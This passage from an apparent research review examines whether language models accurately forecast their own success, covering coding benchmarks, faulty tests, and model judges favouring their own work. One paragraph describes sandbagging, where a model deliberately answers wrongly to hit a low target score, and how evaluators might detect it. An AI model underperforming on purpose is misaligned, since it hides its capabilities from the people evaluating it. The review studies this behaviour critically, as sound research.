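Here w is the profit so far, u(w) is the value the model places on it, and p is the cutoff. A model that maximized average profit would have a cutoff of 50%. A cutoff of 80% implies strong risk aversion, with each additional dollar worth a quarter as much as the one before. By this measure, all the models were risk averse. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their forecasts, but those forecasts were too high, which reduced profits.

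The researchers also take this as evidence that the models report their confidence reliably. The consistent cutoffs do support that view, but the calculation of value adds little. The researchers checked that u rises with profit, as it should for a rational agent, but the equation guarantees this for any cutoff between 0 and 100%.

A high cutoff can also have causes other than risk aversion. The instructions were to decline any contract the model was not confident about, and a model that obeyed them would have a cutoff well above 50%. A model might also discount its own forecasts, treating a stated 80% as roughly an even chance. Such a model would still have a consistent cutoff, so this analysis would class it as sincere but risk averse. The model also wrote its forecast just before its decision, on the same line, so it may have chosen the decision to agree with the forecast.

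The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model's choices are related to its stated confidence, but weaker evidence that the stated numbers are its best estimates. A better test would be to ask for the decisions alone, in a separate conversation, and check whether they still follow the forecasts. Preliminary results in *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?* suggest that recent frontier models can base decisions on confidence in their own knowledge. The report attributes some differences between question formats to each model's decision threshold, which can make its behavior look overconfident or underconfident.

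Barkan and colleagues describe another situation in which a model's estimate of its ability would affect its results. Researchers worry that a model might sandbag, or deliberately score low on a test to hide what it can do. Suppose a model wants to answer 40 of 100 questions correctly and expects to succeed on 80% of those it attempts. It attempts 50 and deliberately gets the rest wrong. If its real success rate is 50%, it will score about 25 instead of 40. Barkan and colleagues expect current models to miss such targets by enough for evaluators to notice. If a model stated inflated forecasts but still hit its target, that would be good evidence that it had a more accurate estimate than the one it gave.

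### Rating a skill from its description

Human self-ratings often concern a whole skill, such as mathematics or leadership. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, similarly asked models to rate themselves on whole tasks. They used 31 datasets, each with its own prediction task, such as predicting whether a mushroom is poisonous or a flight will be delayed. Before seeing any cases, the model read a description of the data and the task, rated its confidence from 1 to 5 and again from 0 to 1, and predicted its own score.

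That score is the chance that the model gives a random positive case, such as a poisonous mushroom, a higher probability than a random negative one. It is the same statistic as AUROC, but here it measures how well the model does the task. GPT-4o scored 0.996 on mushrooms and 0.51 on flight delays, which is close to guessing. A model that judged its own skills accurately would therefore have reported large differences between tasks.

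The ratings of the three smaller models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, had little or no correlation with their scores. GPT-4o's ratings were moderately informative. The spread of a model's predictions across individual cases was a better guide, and it accounted for about 60% of the variation in GPT-4o's scores (R² = 0.605). A model that gives everybody nearly the same probability is usually doing badly, and a researcher can check the spread without knowing any of the correct answers.

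One reason for the poor ratings may be that these models don't have a well-defined level of skill in each subject. Ren and colleagues also had the models predict other columns of the same datasets, and performance varied widely between columns. Only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's scores lay between datasets. But some columns are harder to predict than others, and when the researchers compared the model's scores with those of a conventional prediction program trained on the correct answers, the share between datasets rose to 53%. Models seem to be better at some subjects than others, but the wide range of difficulty within each subject obscures much of that difference.

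The study tested only discrimination, so its correlations provide no evidence of inflation or deflation.

### Comparisons with people

In a 2025 *Memory & Cognition* study, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues asked people and four language models the same kinds of questions to compare how well they forecast their own success. The tasks included trivia, predicting the results of American football games and Academy Awards, and identifying drawings in a game like Pictionary. Bittel, in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a Carnegie Mellon University news article, reports that both groups tended to be overconfident beforehand and had similar success rates. Barkan and colleagues report that the models in that study distinguished their successes from their failures about as well as people or better, with AUROC values close to those Barkan's team found on coding tasks.

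Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, looked at how models' forecasts change with difficulty. They gave models ten multiple-choice questions at a time in physics, chemistry and biology, ranging from high-school to expert level, and asked how many they could answer correctly. They collected the answers separately and compared the results with Moore and Healy's (2008) data on people.

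People tend to overestimate themselves on hard tests and underestimate themselves on easy ones. Moore and Healy attribute this to imperfect information. Someone who is unsure how hard a test is will guess a score near what they usually get, which is too high if the test is hard and too low if it is easy. The models showed the same pattern, but their forecasts changed less with difficulty than people's did. The comparison is rough because the original questions were not available and the models answered different ones.

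BigCodeBench was hard enough that every model predicted more successes than it achieved, but this gap might shrink or reverse on easier tasks. The contract experiment is somewhat better evidence of persistent optimism, because the models still forecast too many successes after repeated feedback about how hard the tasks were.

Xu and colleagues also compared forecasts with ratings that models gave with each answer. The table shows the calibration error, the average distance in percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy, regardless of direction.

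| Model and subject | Answered correctly | Error when rated with the answer | Error when forecast in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, expert chemistry | 34% | 51 | 22 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, expert chemistry | 32% | 52 | 22 |
| GPT-4o, expert chemistry | 38% | 49 | 16 |
| Llama 3 70B, college biology | 90% | 1 | 17 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, college biology | 89% | 4 | 17 |
| GPT-4o, college biology | 95% | 4 | 4 |

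Forecasting greatly reduced the error in expert chemistry, where the models did badly, but increased it for Llama and Claude in college biology, where the models did well. Lower forecasts on both subjects would produce this pattern, so much of the apparent improvement for those two models may be a general reduction in stated confidence. GPT-4o's error fell in chemistry without rising in biology, and its forecasts followed difficulty more closely than the other two models' did.

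Averaged over all nine combinations of subject and level, forecasting in advance cut the error from 27 points to 14.5 for Llama, from 33 to 14 for Claude and from 23 to 13 for GPT-4o. (The paper's column of averages has the Claude and GPT-4o figures the wrong way round, so the 58% reduction it credits to GPT-4o belongs to Claude.)

People were less overconfident than models with similar accuracy in a study by Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*. Participants answered 66% of yes-or-no questions correctly and estimated their accuracy at 70% on average, while the models overestimated theirs by much more. The difference came mainly from answers they were unsure of. When people and models were completely sure, they were overconfident by about the same amount, but as their stated confidence fell, people's bias shrank and the models' bias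 grew. People gave a confidence of exactly 50% for nearly 35% of their answers, acknowledging that they were guessing.

These ratings were given with the answers, not before them, so they do not contradict Cash and colleagues' finding that people and models are both overconfident in advance. Together, the studies suggest that whether people look more modest than models depends on the questions and on when they are asked to rate themselves.

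### The search for a Dunning-Kruger pattern

Several studies have tested language models for the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves the most, which David Dunning and Justin Kruger described in 1999. *The Confidence-Competence Gap in Large Language Models* (2023), an early attempt, found both misplaced confidence and correct answers given with little confidence, and compared these results with the human effect. But any imperfect forecaster will make both kinds of error, whatever its level of skill.

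*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) made a more systematic comparison by having six models answer multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages and give a confidence score with each answer. Weaker models such as Mistral and Phi-3 overrated themselves more than GPT-4o did. The models were also more overconfident about rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog than about common ones such as Python. As an earlier section explained, subtracting performance from self-ratings that barely vary produces the same pattern, and the paper acknowledges that the effect might be purely statistical.

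The paper also measured confidence by showing a model pairs of questions and asking which it was more confident about. It turned these choices into scores with methods designed for ranking players in games, then rescaled them from 0 to 1. This is a reasonable way to rank questions by confidence, but subtracting accuracy from the scores can't show whether the model is overconfident, because a model that expects to get every question wrong could make the same choices as one that expects to get them all right.

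The paper's correlations are even harder to interpret. The paper measures overestimation as the difference between the two kinds of confidence score, without using actual performance. This measure correlates positively with performance (.775 across languages), so "overestimation" is greater where models do well, which is the opposite of a Dunning-Kruger pattern. The paper lists exactly the same correlations and p-values across models as across languages. This looks like a copying error, because one of the p-values, about 0.00000002, is far smaller than a rank correlation among six models can produce.

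The forecasts in the BigCodeBench experiment give little support for a Dunning-Kruger effect. Subtracting performance from the forecasts makes the effect easier to find, but only the Claude family showed the expected trend. The newest models tested, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025, and later models may show a different trend. Barkan and colleagues expect that calibration could improve rapidly.

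### Forecasts for the model and for others

Comparing a model's forecasts with its later results shows how far off the forecasts were and whether they were too high or too low. Forecasts that are too high could reflect optimism about the model itself or about any agent attempting the task. Barkan and colleagues could not distinguish between these because they asked each model only about its own chances, not about a generic agent's.

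Xu and colleagues came closer to this comparison. They had models estimate scores while playing different people, such as an expert, a layman and a randomly chosen person, and then measured how well the models answered in each role. They took the gap between estimated and measured scores in each role and subtracted the model's gap when speaking for itself. This is the measure of self-specific inflation described earlier, with the sign reversed.

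Playing an expert raised the models' confidence and playing a layman lowered it, while accuracy stayed about the same. GPT-4o and Llama also forecast lower scores for a randomly chosen person than for themselves. This need not be self-enhancement, since a random person probably would do worse on a college physics test. The forecast is reasonable for people but wrong for the model, which kept answering about as well as before. Stereotypes had similar effects. For example, models were more confident when playing an Asian person than a person of another race, and less confident when playing a woman than a person of another gender. The forecasts therefore depend heavily on the character in the prompt, and the default character, a capable AI assistant, may carry its own stereotype of competence.

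Discrimination does not settle the question either, since some tasks are hard for every model. The contract experiment used only tasks that all the models had solved or all had failed, so a model could have chosen perfectly by judging only how hard each task was in general. The remaining 676 BigCodeBench tasks, on which the models' results differed, would make a better test. Researchers could check whether each model's forecasts predict its own successes on those tasks better than another model's forecasts do. If they do not, the forecasts probably reflect how hard the tasks look in general.

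## Success estimates made during and after a task

Once a model has begun a task, it can inspect its attempt, so its estimate of success should be more accurate than a forecast made in advance. For a well-calibrated forecaster, useful evidence makes the estimates vary more between attempts, while their average stays at the success rate. If the average was too high at first, seeing the work should lower the estimates, most of all for attempts that are going wrong.

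### Estimates before, during and after a repair

Kaddour and colleagues drew their 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from real changes to software projects. The agent gets a project's code and a description of the change, edits the code, and succeeds if its edits (the patch) pass hidden tests. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks.

Fresh copies of the same models then estimated the chance of success. Before the work began, a copy could read the project's files but not run anything. A quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the run, a copy saw the agent's steps so far. After the run, a copy saw the finished patch but not the steps that led to it. The table gives the average estimates and success rates in percent.

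| Model | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | After | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70 | 67 | 63 | 47 | 73 | 35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99 | 87 | 80 | 67 | 77 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64 | 58 | 37 | 17 | 61 | 27 |

Seeing the finished patch lowered Gemini's average estimate from 99%, which had left almost no room to rate one task above another. It made little difference to the other two models. GPT's gap grew from 35 points to 38, and Claude's shrank from 37 to 34.

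The patch didn't help the models tell good work from bad either. These are the AUROC values, with 95% intervals where the paper's text gives them:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |

All three models scored lower when shown the patch than without it. Kaddour and colleagues call this consistency suggestive but note that no single difference is statistically significant. The consistency is weak evidence, because three independent differences would all point the same way by chance a quarter of the time, and these three come from the same 100 tasks. The intervals are wide because each model succeeded only 22 to 35 times, and every interval extends down to 0.5, the value expected from guessing.

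One case shows how a patch might mislead a reviewer. The task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work began, the estimated chance of success was 45%, because the agent might not know the exact name of an internal setting. The reviewer of the finished patch thought its logic seemed sound and raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts reviewers from how hard the task was. They chose this case to illustrate that idea, so it can't show how often this happens.

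They also report that, across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%. A failed attempt was thus between five and six times as likely to get a high estimate as a successful one was to get a low estimate. But this asymmetry adds little information beyond the average gap, because a model that answered 75% every time would give all its failures high estimates and none of its successes low ones, without having assessed any of them. The figures are more useful for deciding which patches to accept. Standard reviewers gave 72% of the failed patches an estimate of at least 70%, so accepting every patch rated that high would let most of the failed ones through.

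### Doubts during the run

One of Kaddour and colleagues' results shows underconfidence, although their abstract says that all of them show overconfidence. Three quarters of the way through the run, Claude's average estimate was 17%, 10 points below its success rate of 27%. Sampling error in a success rate from 100 tasks is about 9 points either way, so the gap is just large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

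The drop in Claude's estimates did not reflect better judgment of its own work. Its calibration error was slightly worse at that point than halfway through (21 points against 19), and its AUROC had fallen from 0.62 at the first check to 0.52. Its estimates had dropped more on the tasks it went on to solve (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points), the opposite of what better judgment would produce. GPT's estimates also fell, with no clear relation to the outcome. Gemini may be an exception, because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the run, but with only 22 successes a change of that size could easily be noise.

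Claude's average estimate rose from 17% with a quarter of the run remaining to 61% for the finished patch. The agent may have fixed its problems in the last quarter, but that can't be the main reason for the rise, since most of the patches failed. Reviewers who watched the run saw false starts and unfinished code and had instructions to consider signs of confusion, while those who judged the finished patch saw only tidy edits. The same model's estimates were somewhat too low during the run and much too high afterward, which is hard to reconcile with a single fixed opinion of its own ability.

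### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

An instruction can also lower a model's estimates. Kaddour and colleagues asked another set of reviewers to look for bugs in the finished patches before giving an estimate. The average estimate fell from 73% to 61% for GPT, from 77% to 62% for Gemini and from 61% to 47% for Claude. Looking for bugs first raised the cost from 23 cents to 52 cents per patch.

Looking for bugs sometimes made a reviewer's estimate more accurate. In one task, a patch was supposed to make an online library catalogue show a new identifier, but it failed. The ordinary reviewer had seen a small, sensible addition and given it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer had followed the data further, noticed that a later function would leave the identifier out, and given it 25%.

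But when success rates are this low, any instruction that lowers a model's estimates will shrink the gap, even if it doesn't help the model find bugs. To check for this, Kaddour and colleagues compared how much the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad patches. A reviewer that finds real bugs should lower its estimates more for bad patches.

GPT lowered its estimates by nearly the same amount on patches that passed (11 points) and patches that failed (12 points). Its calibration error was 30 points after the bug hunt, while a standard statistical correction, which fits the original estimates to the known results, reduced it to 1 point. A reviewer that answered 35% for every patch would also have almost no calibration error, so the correction's low error does not show that the estimates distinguish passing patches from failing ones.

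After the bug hunt, Gemini lowered its estimates by 5 points on good patches and 18 on bad ones, and Claude lowered its estimates by 8 and 16. The larger drops on bad patches seem to reflect real information about patch quality. AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini and from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude, but neither increase is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09). Claude's interval after the bug hunt, 0.51 to 0.76, is entirely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

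The bug-hunting instruction also made the models agree less often, but their shared predictions were more often right. In advance, all three models' estimates fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the bug-hunting instruction, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those. Some of this improvement comes from the lower estimates alone, because most patches failed and a model that predicts failure more often will be right more often.

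When estimates are combined, the more cautious result is again the less informative one. When Kaddour and colleagues took the lower of GPT's estimates from before and after the work, the gap shrank to 29 points and AUROC was 0.57. Taking the higher one widened the gap to 44 points but gave an AUROC of 0.68. With so few successes, the difference in AUROC may be due to chance.

### An agent estimating its own run

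All these estimates are self-ratings only in a loose sense. Kaddour and colleagues define the quantity as the chance that an agent built on the same model will succeed. The published excerpts of the reviewer's instructions refer to "the proposed patch" without naming an author. An engineer who reviews an unsigned patch and rates it too highly is a lenient reviewer, and nobody would call that vanity, even if the patch later turned out to be hers. (A smaller comparison of the models' ratings of their own and other models' patches belongs to the next section.)

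In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues had each agent estimate its own chance of success during and after the task. They used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of the same kind. They tested five models from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, counting GPT 5.1 with and without hidden reasoning as two. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or a script. After every call it estimated the chance that it would resolve the issue with the calls it had left, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work. The instructions stressed that the researchers were judging the accuracy of its estimates rather than its success at the task.

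These tasks, unlike the short coding tasks described earlier, were too long for a model to solve in its hidden reasoning, so the researchers could leave that reasoning on. Each attempt has only one outcome, so any growth during a run in the gap between estimated and actual success must come from changes in the estimates.

All ten models were overconfident. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident, on average, as it worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. Models with hidden reasoning did no better than those without it, although Barkan and colleagues had expected reasoning training to encourage models to notice their mistakes.

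Early in a run, the Sonnet models became better at discriminating between tasks they would solve and tasks they would fail. Their confidence rose on both, but faster on the tasks they would solve. As their confidence on the other tasks caught up, discrimination fell below its starting level. The models seem to have treated any progress as a good sign, including progress towards a wrong answer. Several improved again when asked to reflect on their submissions.

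By contrast, all of OpenAI's models except GPT 5.1 with reasoning became better at separating successes from failures as they worked. The improvement between the estimates made after the first tool call and the final estimates was significant for GPT-4o, GPT 4.1, o1 and GPT 5.1 without reasoning. Seeing its own work can therefore help a model tell its successes from its failures, but its average estimate may not move closer to its actual success rate.

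The Sonnet models' confidence rose, whereas Claude Opus 4.5's fell in the study by Kaddour and colleagues. The two studies used different models, benchmarks and instructions, any of which might account for the difference, so the contrast doesn't establish that a model is more confident in a run when the run is its own. A cleaner comparison would ask for estimates of the same recorded run, in the same wording, from the agent that produced it and from a fresh copy that had only read the record. If the agent gave the higher estimate, that would be evidence of something specific to rating oneself.

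### Effort and ability instead of confidence

The evidence so far comes from questions about the chance of success. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) used a wider set of questions. Twelve models answered problems from 38 tasks, which ranged from coding and mathematics to translation and moral judgment. After each answer, the model rated seven things from 1 to 10, without being given definitions: the effort the task took, its understanding, its ability, how pleasant the task was, its self-esteem, the relevance of the task to its goals and, always last, its confidence. The researchers reversed the effort scale so that low effort counted as a prediction of success.

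Ratings of confidence and ability were too optimistic in almost every case. Effort ratings were closer to actual performance on average, and for several models they were too pessimistic. All the ratings concerned the same answers, so the gap between ratings and performance varied across questions only because the ratings did. A researcher who had asked only about effort might have reported that some of these models underrate themselves.

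The size of that gap should be interpreted cautiously, however, because none of these ratings is a probability. Suppose a model rates its effort at 5 and its confidence at 9 on every problem, without assessing any of them. Reversed and converted to a scale from 0 to 100%, the effort rating becomes 56%, which looks well calibrated on any test where the model gets about half the answers right. The confidence rating converts to 89%, which looks badly inflated on the same test. Bhattacharyya and colleagues recognize this problem for ratings of pleasantness, whose low calibration error they attribute to values close to the mean.

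Effort has better support than pleasantness because it also distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones well, as measured by AUROC, which doesn't depend on how a researcher converts the scale. The best single rating beat confidence by about 7 to 10 points of AUROC (on a scale from 0 to 100), depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks. Part of that advantage is an artifact, because the best of seven ratings, chosen after seeing the results, will usually beat any one of them. But the best rating was nearly always effort or ability, which chance alone would not produce. Effort was most useful on problems that needed several steps of reasoning, and ability and confidence were most useful on factual questions. Self-esteem hardly predicted correctness.

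Bhattacharyya and colleagues offer some evidence that effort ratings contain information about the particular model, not just the difficulty of the problem. Larger models gave lower effort ratings than smaller ones on the same tasks, and the ratings still predicted errors after the researchers controlled for answer length and outside ratings of difficulty. However, larger models may just use such scales differently, and the researchers do not claim to have shown introspection.

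In a separate trial, the models could decline hard questions after reflecting on one of these topics. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to answer every question, it got 28% right. When it could decline, it got 35% of the questions it answered right after reflecting on its confidence, and 39% after reflecting on effort. Gemini 3 Flash barely improved, from 52% to 53% at best, although its ratings beforehand gave some indication of where it would fail. A model's ratings can therefore help predict its failures even when it doesn't use that information to decide which questions to decline.

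This evidence does not show why confidence ratings tend to be high. High ratings of confidence and ability flatter the model, but effort has no obvious flattering answer, because low effort suggests talent and high effort suggests diligence. A wish to look good would therefore inflate ratings of confidence and ability more than ratings of effort. But so would a habit learned from text in which people who state their confidence usually say it is high.

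### How far faulty tests explain the gap

All the coding results above use hidden tests to decide whether a solution is correct. Several audits in 2026 showed that many of those tests are wrong. The two kinds of fault need to be counted separately, because tests that reject correct work widen the gap between estimated and measured success, while tests that accept incomplete work narrow it.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that the description did not mention. For example, one test imported a function called get_annotation, so a patch that fixed the problem but used another name failed.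 In another 18.8%, the tests checked features beyond those described. One description, for instance, covered only one of the three bugs tested. These two groups make up about 75 tasks, or 15% of the benchmark.

SWE-bench Pro, which Kaddour and colleagues used, also has many faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated pipeline found 27.4% of the 731 public tasks broken and human reviewers found 34.1%. Those totals include tasks whose main fault is that their tests are too weak to catch incomplete work, which make up 4.1% of tasks according to the pipeline and 9.4% according to the reviewers. Without them, the share of tasks likely to fail correct work is 23% by the pipeline's count and 25% by the reviewers'.

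In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. The instructions left out or contradicted requirements in 156 tasks (21% of the benchmark). Another 247 had faults in the grading scripts or the computing environment. Such faults can also cause correct work to fail, but many of the repairs addressed problems such as timeouts, which may affect one run and not the next, so the count doesn't show how many successes were lost. A further 56 tasks gave away part of the answer or had tests that were too weak, and the remaining 21 had miscellaneous problems.

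The three counts of 21%, 23% and 25% are fairly close. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) report a higher figure in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*. They had two language models read each task's description and tests, and both models judged the tests too strict in 35% of the public Pro tasks and 23% of the Verified ones.

A simple model shows what such faults could do to the gap. Let q be the share of tasks whose tests reject correct work. Assume that no patch ever passes those tests, and that the agent really solves the same share r of faulty tasks as of sound ones. The measured success rate T is then (1 − q) × r, so:

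r = T / (1 − q)

With q at 24%, GPT's success rate rises from 35% to 46%. The table shows each model's remaining gap, in percentage points, with q at 24% and at 35%.

| Model | Reported gap | Gap if 24% of tasks are faulty | Gap if 35% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 38 | 27 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55 | 48 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34 | 25 | 19 |

By this estimate, strict tests account for roughly a quarter of GPT's and Claude's gaps, or up to half if the higher figure is used, and for much less of Gemini's. The estimate overstates the tests' effect because it assumes that nothing passes a faulty test, whereas leading agents on SWE-bench Verified passed 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged.

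Test errors would fully explain the models' overestimates if the tests had wrongly failed 38 of GPT's 100 patches, 55 of Gemini's and 34 of Claude's. If the sample resembled the whole benchmark, about 24 of the 100 tasks were faulty, which is too few to fully explain any model's overestimate. Even if 35 tasks were faulty, only Claude's overestimate could be fully explained, and Claude would need to have written correct patches for 34 of those 35 while solving 27 of the other 65.

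Aggarwal and Hu estimated the effect of overly strict tests on SWE-bench Verified more directly. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the strict tests, then regraded 2,186 failed patches from the 30 best public submissions, and 61% of the patches passed. Counting all of these as correct would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each submission, or 7 to 12 percentage points. This is an upper limit, because loosened tests also pass some incorrect patches. When the model loosened tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of the agents that Barkan and colleagues tested were weaker than these submissions and would have written fewer correct patches for a strict test to reject, so the faulty tests probably added no more than 7 to 12 points to their gaps. The faulty tests can't explain why the Sonnet models grew more confident during a run, since the grade was the same at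 every step.

Tests that accept incorrect patches offset part of the correction. Aggarwal and Hu cite an earlier project in which stronger tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original Verified tests had accepted. If the same were true of GPT's 35 successes on SWE-bench Pro, only 28 would be real. Correcting for both kinds of error, with tests too strict on 24% of tasks, gives a success rate of 37%, close to the uncorrected 35%. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, since the audits found weak tests in fewer than 10% of the Pro tasks.

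Copied answers also inflate agents' success rates, which makes the agents' forecasts look less inflated. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 Verified tasks that its reviewers considered nearly impossible, in at least one case apparently because it remembered details of the software's later release. On SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied published solutions from the internet on 351 tasks. With this copying blocked, only 237 of the successes remained.

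Faulty grades also count some correct patches as failures, which might hide some of the models' ability to tell good patches from bad ones, but the effect is small. If 24% of tasks are faulty and the faults are unrelated to GPT's estimates, wrongly failed patches would make up 17% of GPT's recorded failures. A reviewer that could perfectly tell correct from incorrect work would then score about 0.92, and GPT's score of 0.58 after the work would correspond to about 0.60 with accurate grades. Faulty tests can therefore explain part of the models' excess confidence, but very little of their failure to recognize which patches were good.

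Measurements of the gap between estimated and actual success also go out of date quickly. On the repaired benchmark, Dan and colleagues report success rates between 87% and 99% for systems built on newer models, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.4%. If a reviewer's estimates for Opus 5's patches still averaged 73%, as GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates did in February, they would be 26 points too low.

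## A model's ratings of its own work and of others' work

GPT-5.2-Codex overrated its own patches by 38 points, but that figure does not show whether it would overrate other systems' patches by as much. Researchers can test this by having a model grade both its own work and other systems' work, then comparing both sets of grades with those from humans or a panel of models, or with answers that a program can verify. Unlike the generic agent in the earlier control, the other systems have real results against which to check the model's ratings.

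Suppose three models each grade 100 of their own answers, of which 60 are correct, and 100 of a rival's answers, of which 40 are correct.

| Grader | Own answers passed | Rival's answers passed | Error on own work | Error on rival's work | Own error minus rival's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient to everyone | 80 | 60 | +20 | +20 | 0 |
| Lenient to itself | 80 | 40 | +20 | 0 | +20 |
| Harsh on itself | 50 | 40 | −10 | 0 | −10 |

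The last column shows the self-specific inflation defined earlier. The top two graders overrate their own work by the same amount, but only one of them applies a different standard to its rival's work.

Early comparisons often didn't have models rate others' work. Moëll (2024), in *Comparing the Efficacy of GPT-4 and Chat-GPT in Mental Health Care*, had both models rate their own answers to 18 mental-health questions. Both models' self-ratings averaged about 9 out of 10, while a psychologist gave GPT-4 8.3 and ChatGPT 6.5. The high self-ratings could reflect self-enhancement or a tendency to rate any answer about 9. The gap between self-rating and psychologist's rating is larger for ChatGPT almost entirely because its answers were weaker.

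### Two meanings of self-enhancement bias

Developers now use language models to grade other models' output because human graders are slow and expensive. In research on these model judges, the term "self-enhancement bias" usually means that a judge favors its own output. *LLM-AS-AN-INTERVIEWER* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) lists self-enhancement bias among the judges' reliability problems, along with sensitivity to the length and order of answers.

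All three graders in the table favor their own output in that sense, because each passes more of its own answers than of its rival's. But one of them still underrates its own work. Its answers are better than its rival's, and the true gap is 10 points larger than the gap in its grades.

A model's preference for its own work is evidence of self-enhancement only when a criterion shows that the preference is stronger than the work merits. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) includes this condition in its definition, which counts only unmerited favor.

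### Patches and summaries

Kaddour and colleagues made a small comparison of this kind on 25 tasks, with these average estimates of success:

| Judge | GPT's patches | Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 72% |

GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches above Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19. GPT also succeeded more often over the full set of 100 tasks (35% against 22%), so both judges had some reason to prefer its work, and GPT's preference for its own patches is not necessarily favoritism.

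If those success rates also hold for the 25 tasks, GPT overrated its own patches by 39 points and Gemini's by 29, so its self-specific inflation was 10 points. Gemini overrated its own patches by 50 points and GPT's by 56, so its self-specific inflation was −6 points. With so few tasks, each success rate could easily be off by 16 points, so neither result is reliably different from zero.

Averaging the two results cancels out the models' success rates, provided that both models judged the same patches, because each rate enters once when a model judges its own work and once when its rival judges that work. On average, the models gave their own patches 73% and each other's 71%. Kaddour and colleagues conclude that self-preference cannot explain the overconfidence they found, and these figures support that conclusion. Most of the overconfidence looks like leniency toward any plausible patch.

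*Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared models' grades for their own summaries with the grades other models gave them. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B summarized 150 documents in English and Chinese, including news stories, medical papers and meeting transcripts. The models then graded the summaries for factual accuracy, coverage of the key facts and conciseness. The researchers took the grade each model gave its own summaries and subtracted the average grade the other models gave them. Claude rated its own summaries more favorably than the other models did, and Llama rated its own less favorably.

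The quality of the summaries doesn't affect this comparison, because all the judges graded the same ones, but the judges' general leniency does. The result would be the same if Claude gave everybody high grades and Llama gave everybody low ones, even if neither treated itself differently. The nearly 200,000 human judgments of the summaries in the benchmark would have been a better criterion, but Min and colleagues used them to check how well the judges' scores correlated with human scores, not to measure self-bias. The study is therefore evidence that Llama rated its own work lower than its peers did, which doesn't necessarily mean that Llama underrated it.

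### Failed tests that judges passed

Pombal and colleagues had twelve models grade their own and one another's work against yes-or-no criteria. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, each criterion was a test that the code should pass, so running the code gives the right answer. The researchers took the tests that each model's code had failed and counted how often a judge wrongly marked them as passed. They then divided the judge's error rate on its own failures by its average error rate on those of unrelated models, leaving out models from the same family. These are the results for six of the judges:

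| Judge | Own failures passed | Others' failures passed | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | +36.1 | 20.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | +19.9 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | +16.6 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | +13.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | −1.3 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.7% | 61.5% | −1.8 | 1.0 |

Eight of the twelve judges were reliably more lenient toward their own failures than toward other models' failures, and none was reliably harsher. The ratio can mislead because it depends heavily on how well the judge grades other models' work. Maverick has a larger difference than Claude but a smaller ratio, since it passes most failed tests regardless of which model wrote the code. GPT-5's ratio is so large partly because it made almost no mistakes about other models' failures.

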